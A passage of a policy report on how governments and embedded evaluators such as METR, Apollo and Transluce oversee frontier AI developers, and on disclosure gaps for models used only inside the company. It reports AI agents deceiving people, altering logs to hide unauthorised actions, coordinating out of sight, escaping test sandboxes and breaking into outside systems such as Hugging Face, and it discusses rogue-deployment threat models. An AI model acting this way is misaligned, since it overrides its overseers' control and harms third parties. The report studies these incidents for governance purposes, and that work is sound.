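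That summer, after the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers who hand over a model without safeguards have to trust the institute to contain it, and the incident gave them a reason to be cautious.

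### Promises to notify governments

Some developers have promised to tell a government when they find a serious danger. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, examined five large American developers and found such promises at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the second level in the company's safety framework. That would trigger a notice fairly early, but the notice need not include the assessment behind it. Anthropic made this promise before it rewrote the framework in February 2026.

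Google DeepMind made a weaker promise. It "aims" to share relevant information if a model reaches a critical capability level, one of the danger thresholds in its framework, and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If managers believe their safeguards have dealt with the danger, they have nothing to report. This could happen in the case the memo describes, where the risk team doubts the safeguards but management may not. Under both promises, the company decides whether the conditions for sharing are met.

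Leading developers also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These allow companies to keep sensitive details from the public but call on them to share more with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". For most of the relevant signatories, the home government is the US government, so AISI has little claim to the information.

The US government's AI task force has since gone further, saying on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A duty limited to security incidents would probably not cover the memo.

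### Should access stay voluntary?

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Two years after Labour took office, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with the companies to develop good practices, some of which may later become formal standards.

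An institute has practical reasons to prefer voluntary agreements. A company may be more willing to share a list of its safeguards' known weaknesses with researchers than with an agency that could fine it for them. The two sides can also agree on a new kind of test within weeks, while a legislature might take years to require it. Governments have expertise that companies want. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI secure its tests, and the NSA can compare a model's hacking skills with classified knowledge of real attacks.

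The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers could give CAISI a few weeks with each significantly more capable model without any new law, and that a compulsory checkpoint would eventually become a tool of political power. The first claim is plausible, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how far cooperation can go, with research on more than 30 advanced systems in two years. But what the White House did in June and September 2026 counts against the second. It restricted models and cut off a foreign tester under a nominally voluntary system, without published criteria that a company could have challenged.

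Critics of voluntary access also object that the institutes learn least when they most need information. A developer loses little by sharing a model that looks safe, but if it is behind schedule or its staff disagree about a danger, it has more reason to send the model late or leave out an awkward document. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because the public record does not show what the institutes asked for but did not receive.

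A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, usually within 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also create a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Model testing would remain voluntary. For three years, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could include the California, New York and Illinois laws.

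## How much do outside evaluators placed inside the companies see?

METR's team at Anthropic can now use almost the same tools and systems as the company's own risk staff. Outside evaluators at OpenAI get selected models, records and documents relevant to an agreed question. Both companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and both can remove confidential evidence from what the evaluators publish. Even so, the evaluators read internal papers and talk to the people who wrote them, which government institutes are not known to do systematically.

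### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began by reviewing documents that Anthropic had already written. Its first review came out on 28 October 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, and covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. For this review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR written answers, some unpublished passages and a draft internal review (METR, 2026). A draft like this can show where a company's own specialists doubted the official account.

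METR used this material again for its next review, which covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also shared an internal review of the new report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey.

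Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold.

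The questionnaire made this result look much weaker. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", which covered everything below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk class, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees had at first given more worrying answers, which Anthropic disclosed when it released the model. The company followed up with them to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, so METR considered the claim about "none of the participants" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

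METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A bank examiner could have questioned them in person.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic's report had not established this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An evaluator reviewing a model that had not been released outside the company would have no such record and would depend much more heavily on internal documents, including ones as flawed as this survey.

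The review ran from 6 March to 27 April 2026, and METR published it on 8 May. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, although the review was openly critical. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

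### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, on how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR studied the internal models that the companies had shared, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

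METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR designed the process to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided this question into means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' disclosures about their own use of agents, according to its *Progress Report*. To judge motive, it drew partly on incidents the companies had privately reported to it. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of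 no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits on the agents to weaken substantially within months. The finding describes models from early 2026, and the companies have since built much more capable ones. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

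The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, but only as a courtesy. METR was frank about the remaining limits:

- Until it approved the use of its non-public information, a company could leave the project without METR saying so. Readers would not have known if another company had taken part and then withdrawn.
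- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR depends on good relations with the companies, and this affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central.

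The last of these resembles the deference Beim found at the New York Fed, but METR has a stronger reason to defer because it needs each company to agree to the next assessment. A bank examiner can return the following year even after offending the bank.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR staff have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, for three weeks each, to test how the companies monitor their own AI agents. In September 2026, Amodei pledged a more permanent arrangement and wanted every frontier developer to do the same. In the passage SE Gyges quotes, the evaluators' job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

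On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun placing METR evaluators inside the company, and it compared them to resident bank examiners. The six METR employees have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up the general veto over publication that it had held in the spring, but it can still require narrow redactions. It also uses Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

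Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess. METR is funded by donations, though developers have given it free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it could financially withstand losing any one company's cooperation.

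Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model use, which METR needed mostly for analysing data.

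METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"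 would have told readers more than "less than two". Both statements were defensible, but the public one was more reassuring. The risk team's memo could be softened in the same way before it reached the public, and only someone with both documents could see the difference.

Because of Anthropic's heavy redactions, readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

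Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, had warned against this kind of result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could join the debate. Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose friendly ones.

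Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who cares about the pace of AI development would also find it hard to dismiss Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers. But the evidence most useful to competitors may also be the most useful for judging the risk. A government official with a duty of confidentiality could read all of it without publishing any, although the public would then have to trust the official instead.

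### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's pledge, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's announcement on 16 November was narrower than his promise. It named four organisations, each covering its own subject.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and could OpenAI detect this? | For the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports |
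| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in ways its tests may have missed? | Samples of the model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
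| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about its training? | Model internals, which it studies with its own software | Some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for good results.)

These terms let the evaluators examine particular subjects in depth. At OpenAI, for example, METR sets its own priorities within the training run it studies, but the two organizations agreed on that run in advance. At Anthropic, METR's staff are more likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to put in an agreement.

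**Scope and duration.** *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, starting in early December, which is shorter than Apollo's four months. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they have not yet settled.

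Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides it with computing power, equipment and desks. Goodfire is a less obvious choice as an independent assessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do excellent work for OpenAI's researchers, but helping them is different from scrutinizing the company from outside.

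**Redaction and disagreement.** OpenAI lets the assessors publish independently but can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential evidence but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both say if restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare terms across companies.

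The rule for conversations with staff is stricter: Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the publication of evidence that does not appear in documents. If a risk officer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and nobody had written this down, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

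Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September promise. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

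### How this differs from bank examination

Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners reasonably describes where the evaluators work and what they can read, but the evaluators lack most of what gives an examiner authority.

| | US bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Statute | Anthropic's invitation | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Who can end it | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI, which need not renew the pilots |
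| Who chooses the staff | The agency | METR supplies the team | Transluce proposes its team, and OpenAI must approve each member |
| Questioning staff | Under oath if necessary | Interviews with willing staff | Discussions, with limits on what Apollo can publish |
| Power to require change | Formal findings, orders and fines | None | None |
| Publication | Mostly forbidden | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |
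| Access to directors | Regular meetings | Published accounts describe interviews with staff | Transluce can approach a board committee |

Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. It has honoured their agreements so far and has allowed criticism that it could have blocked. But the arrangement has not yet faced a hard test, such as a finding that would force the company to delay an important model. Anthropic's incentive to continue also depends on publicity, because it would have to explain why it had expelled its evaluators. That would probably deter an abrupt expulsion, but it would do less to prevent a gradual narrowing of access when an agreement comes up for renewal.

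**Power to require change.** An evaluator who finds a dangerous weakness can tell the company and, within limits, the public. Objecting sometimes works. After METR objected to Anthropic's claim about the staff survey, METR expected the company to correct it. But correcting a report is easy, and METR could not have ordered Anthropic to repeat the survey or to stop using the model until it had done so. Even an evaluator's strongest criticism is non-binding, like the "observations" that American bank examiners now use for lesser weaknesses.

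**Numbers and independence.** The New York Fed had about 20 supervisors for a typical large bank in 2014, compared with METR's team of six at Anthropic. Those six can also examine less than their number suggests, because they have to understand a technology that changes within months. SE Gyges considers METR understaffed and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties.

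Bank agencies have long had the same problem and limit it by rotating staff and banning some job moves for a year. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for evaluators. Such rules could become hard to apply strictly, because few people outside the companies know enough to assess frontier models.

No law requires METR or Apollo Research to look for a particular danger or to report it. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for the government, and an inspector general may later investigate what the examiner missed. But the evaluators' work can tell the public far more than an examiner's does, because bank agencies keep nearly all their findings secret, while METR has published detailed criticism of a named company's reasoning. An official with full powers and a strict duty of secrecy could more easily make a developer fix a problem, but the public might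 never hear about it.

An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, according to its updates page. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer might cite such incidents as a reason to keep its most valuable papers on its own premises.

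**Access to directors.** Transluce's access resembles an examiner's in one respect. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee can halt a release, and it will see the findings even if OpenAI removes the evidence from the public version. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about them. If Transluce found the weakness described in the risk team's memo, it could tell the committee, but not the public or a regulator.

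## What would outsiders learn about AI systems used only inside the company?

While a company uses a new model only internally, the public has no right to learn anything about it, and a few state agencies can expect little more than a confidential summary. Most disclosure duties begin when the company releases the model. Outside evaluators working in the company's offices could hear of a problem within days, but only because the company lets them in. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. California's incident reporting rule did not apply, so the public found out from a victim, the companies, journalists and a lawsuit.

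### The months before release

Much of the argument for watching this period comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research primer by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). They reasoned that a developer always has its newest model before anyone else does, and that the most valuable work it can give the model is AI research. A company that was ahead could use the model to extend its lead, and might then prefer to keep its best models to itself, perhaps for as long as they were useful.

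Their main fear was that a model with its own aims would gain computing power and shape its successor's training while staff believed it was doing its job. They also worried that a company might gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. They admitted that little was known about what companies did. It was plausible that companies used internal models with incomplete safeguards, but there was no public evidence either way.

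*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) describes the practice in more detail. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Companies allow this freedom because the users are employees, the company controls the environment, and a model that keeps refusing is a poor research tool. But these reasons mainly address misuse by people and are less reassuring if the model itself goes beyond its instructions.

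Models now do much of the work of developing AI. In 2024 Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, according to Stix and colleagues. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code, and the company's securities filing of October 2026 put the share for September above 90%. Writing code is only part of research, and these figures do not show who decided what to build. A better guide to how much the models contribute is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Kwon and Casper also quote Sam Altman's more ambitious goals for OpenAI, which are an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

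Outsiders rarely know how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. California requires a developer to publish a model's release date, but not the date staff first used it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The gap may be shorter now that companies release models more often. Some models stay internal because the company has no plan to release them.

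### Why most duties start at release

The California Legislature defined "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or build it into other software, and the New York State Senate's text uses the same definition. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments only when it deploys a model. The company's own engineers are not a third party, so they can use the model for months before the public report is due. Lending the model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment either, but selling it to a few chosen customers does, so a company can't avoid the report by keeping a release small.

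In 2025 some people still hoped that the word "deploy" would cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and found that most used the term loosely enough to include more than public release. California and New York defined the term in a way that excludes internal use, which they dealt with separately through the quarterly summaries.

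The timing of the public report also encourages secrecy slightly, because a company that postpones a release postpones the report too. The report takes little work to write, so few companies would delay a profitable product just to avoid it. But a company that already wanted to keep a model to itself would have one more reason to do so.

Internal models are also harder to assess because they may keep changing. A company that sells a model needs a stable version for its customers, which testers can examine. Kwon and Casper point out that engineers can keep training an internal model and connecting it to new systems without ever reaching a natural point for a fresh assessment. The state laws require a new public report when a company releases a substantially modified model, but they do not define what change to an internal model would require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries.

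A released model also attracts complaints, independent research and press coverage, any of which can alert an official, while an internal model attracts none of these. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since officials need information to know what to investigate, and often only an investigation could produce it. Regulators of other dangerous technologies act before a product reaches the market. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin. Stix and colleagues also found early controls on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. They proposed that AI companies write a system card before *internal* deployment, which none of the three state laws requires, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

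### One model from March to August

An example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose it is 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws will also be in force, and a large developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU code. It finishes training a model on 12 March, and its engineers begin using the model on 1 April. On 10 May, monitoring staff discover that the model took an unauthorised action while writing software and then altered a log to hide it. On 13 May, the risk team sends senior management its memo, warning that the model may be dangerous and its safeguards too weak. The company retrains the model and releases it on 16 August. It sends its summaries to the states at the end of each quarter.

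| Channel | Who learns | Earliest likely date | What they would learn | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Everyone | 16 August | Summaries of risk assessments, perhaps without the May behaviour | Date fixed by law, contents partly interpretation |
| Quarterly state summary | Agencies in three states | 30 June | Perhaps a sentence about the memo's warning | Interpretation |
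| State incident report | Agencies in three states | 13 May in New York and Illinois, 25 May in California | A short description of the behaviour, or nothing | Interpretation |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office | 16 August | The company's detailed case for release, including how it used the model | The code, if the company releases the model in the EU |
| Institute testing | A government AI institute | July | How the model behaves in the institute's own tests | The company's consent |
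| Embedded evaluator | A few outside specialists | Mid-May | The memo, the logs and what staff say about them | The company's consent and the agreed scope |
| Bank-style supervisor | Officials | Late May | The memo, and its authors' answers to questions | Hypothetical, since no such power exists |

**The incident report** depends most on interpretation. The model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, the only kind of incident that a company may have to report before anybody is hurt. It did so during ordinary work, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply. But the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company judges this first. Its lawyers could argue that one altered log in one coding task falls well short. The memo would weaken that argument, but no state official has it.

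The state summary would cover the memo only if the memo counts as an "assessment of catastrophic risk". The company might call it a preliminary warning and finish its formal assessment in July. The states would then first hear of the problem on 30 September, six weeks after the model's release.

**The public report** has a firm date, but its contents are less certain. The law requires summaries of the risk assessments for the model the company releases. The company has retrained the model since May, so it could argue that the earlier behaviour belonged to a different version and leave it out. A company may also miss the date, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing in the case Forlini reported.

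The Model Report would probably be the fullest account officials are entitled to receive, but it would arrive three months after the memo. The AI Office would have known about the model much earlier, because a developer must notify it when training crosses the EU's computing threshold. The office could try to request the memo in May, but the company might answer that the AI Act did not yet apply.

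The last three entries depend on who has access. An institute might discover the same tendency in July, but it would have to rely on the company to mention the memo. At Anthropic, METR's team could come across the memo in its daily work. At OpenAI, Apollo Research studies attempts to subvert the company's controls, so the altered log would fall within its subject, whereas METR's pilot covers a single training run and might miss it. The date for the supervisor assumes that the company sends officials its risk team's reports every month. An official who relied on quarterly board papers might not hear until July, if at all.

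If the company decides in June to keep the model for its own use, the public report never becomes due. The Model Report probably doesn't either, which would leave the AI Office with only the company's general safety framework. Outsiders would be entitled to only the state summaries and perhaps an incident report, the documents that depend most on the company's own judgement.

### The break-ins of 2026

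This is close to what happened at OpenAI. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research prototype that the company never intended to release. They were taking a hacking test, whereas the example involves writing software for engineers, but the case still shows which channels carried information about an internal model, and how quickly.

OpenAI later set out the dates in a technical report on the incident.

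| Date | Who learned | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Agents in a hacking test were probing the internal network | An automated alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | An intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | An automated alert |
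| 16 July | The public | Somebody had hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | A further alert, then a comparison of evidence |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |

About eight weeks passed between the May observations and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the hack. After the 27 June alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Responders shut down the compromised service on 5 July, but OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were involved.

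The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI (2026) also said in the announcement that it was regularly briefing its board-level Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had told law enforcement and other authorities, and OpenAI also notified the EU. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office also told the outlet that the law was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, since an agency that receives reports of every minor fault may overlook a serious one, but here the threshold excluded a multi-day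 attack on another company.

The confidential quarterly summaries might have filled the gap, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Later that month, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, although it had originally opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

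Board papers would probably not have helped a supervisor catch the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, even the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the agents had built a message board, or understand how significant it was, so they could hardly have warned the directors. An official with access to the security team's records would have had a better chance. That official could have read about the alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July, and asked why tests were starting again on 7 July. Asking that would have taken technical skill and a habit of reading low-level incident records that even the company's leaders had not fully absorbed.

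OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist to work on its premises for a total of six days, without payment. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what the report noted. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problem and the earlier incidents during training. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely largely on OpenAI for what its staff knew in May and June. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what the staff knew was still an open question.

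### Incidents that nobody had noticed

Anthropic took longer to discover its models' break-ins. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. One case involved an internal research model. The earliest dated from April, about three months before anyone found it.

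Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It had identified all three cases by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, outsiders might never have known about them. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, and for publishing what it found without any apparent pressure from a victim, though it began only after another company's incident had become public.

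A supervisor who requested Anthropic's risk papers in May or June would have found nothing about these cases, because no one at the company knew of them. The supervisor could still have asked how the company confirmed that its test environments were sealed and who read the records afterwards. Anthropic now says that checking internet access before the tests and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Bank examiners ask this kind of question about controls, and can find a weakness before anyone has written a memo about it.

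Embedded evaluators with access to the test records could have found the intrusions if they had thought to search for them. Anthropic needed only two days to find them in 141,006 runs once it knew what to look for. But a small outside team would have had no particular reason in May to look for that specific problem.

Government testers at AISI saw similar behaviour in their own tests, where agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testing can therefore reveal a dangerous tendency without access to company papers, but AISI could not have learned from its tests that the same tendency had already caused break-ins elsewhere. OpenAI's July announcement cites AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face hack, but mentions no AISI test of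 the prototype that did most of the damage.

Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover these two cases either. About four months passed before Reuters reported the link, which shows that outsiders can infer little from a company's silence.

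California's Attorney General obtained a broader figure by investigating. According to the lawsuit he filed on 16 November, OpenAI officials told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The suit alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

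OpenAI disputes this account. It says it published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. It also says that every major AI company has identified the same problem. The court has yet to test these claims. The number 80 is also a poor guide to severity, since a "loss of control" might mean anything from a harmless breach of instructions to an attack on another company. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face hack. An outsider would need the internal records of the other incidents to check that, and the Attorney General says he could not get them even with a subpoena.

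## Should AI regulators have the access bank supervisors have?

The case for letting AI regulators read a developer's internal papers is stronger than the case for giving them all of a bank supervisor's powers. Access requires a statute, officials with enough expertise to understand the papers, and a penalty for companies that refuse. Deciding what a company must do about a danger is harder, because there is no agreed measure of AI risk and officials may misuse wide discretion. Critics of such discretion can point to two US government actions in 2026, both involving Anthropic.

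### The case for supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervising an industry is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the regulator's aim, that aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three conditions.

A regulator would have few companies to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. If each had about 20 supervisors, as a typical large bank under the New York Fed did in 2014, the regulator would need 100 to 200 people. That is a lot of specialists to recruit, but far fewer than it would need to supervise every company that uses AI.

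The technology also changes faster than legislators can rewrite rules. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to compute them. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that applied to models based on the computation used to train them. An official with discretion could ask about a new technique as soon as it appeared.

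AI companies hold most of the information officials need. Wills expects supervisors to learn of new AI abilities before the public does, and to monitor how developers use their own AI tools. He proposes that they begin with regular reports, then ask for more information about anything worrying.

A company can also learn to satisfy a fixed reporting requirement without becoming safer. No reporting rule would have anticipated the flaw that METR found in the questionnaire used in Anthropic's staff survey. Companies have a harder time preparing for officials who can ask for any document and rerun a test that gave a surprising result.

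Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, wants a technically capable agency that engages deeply with companies on what they build and how they test it. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter. She thinks companies' commercial interest in launching quickly would put pressure on any check required before release.

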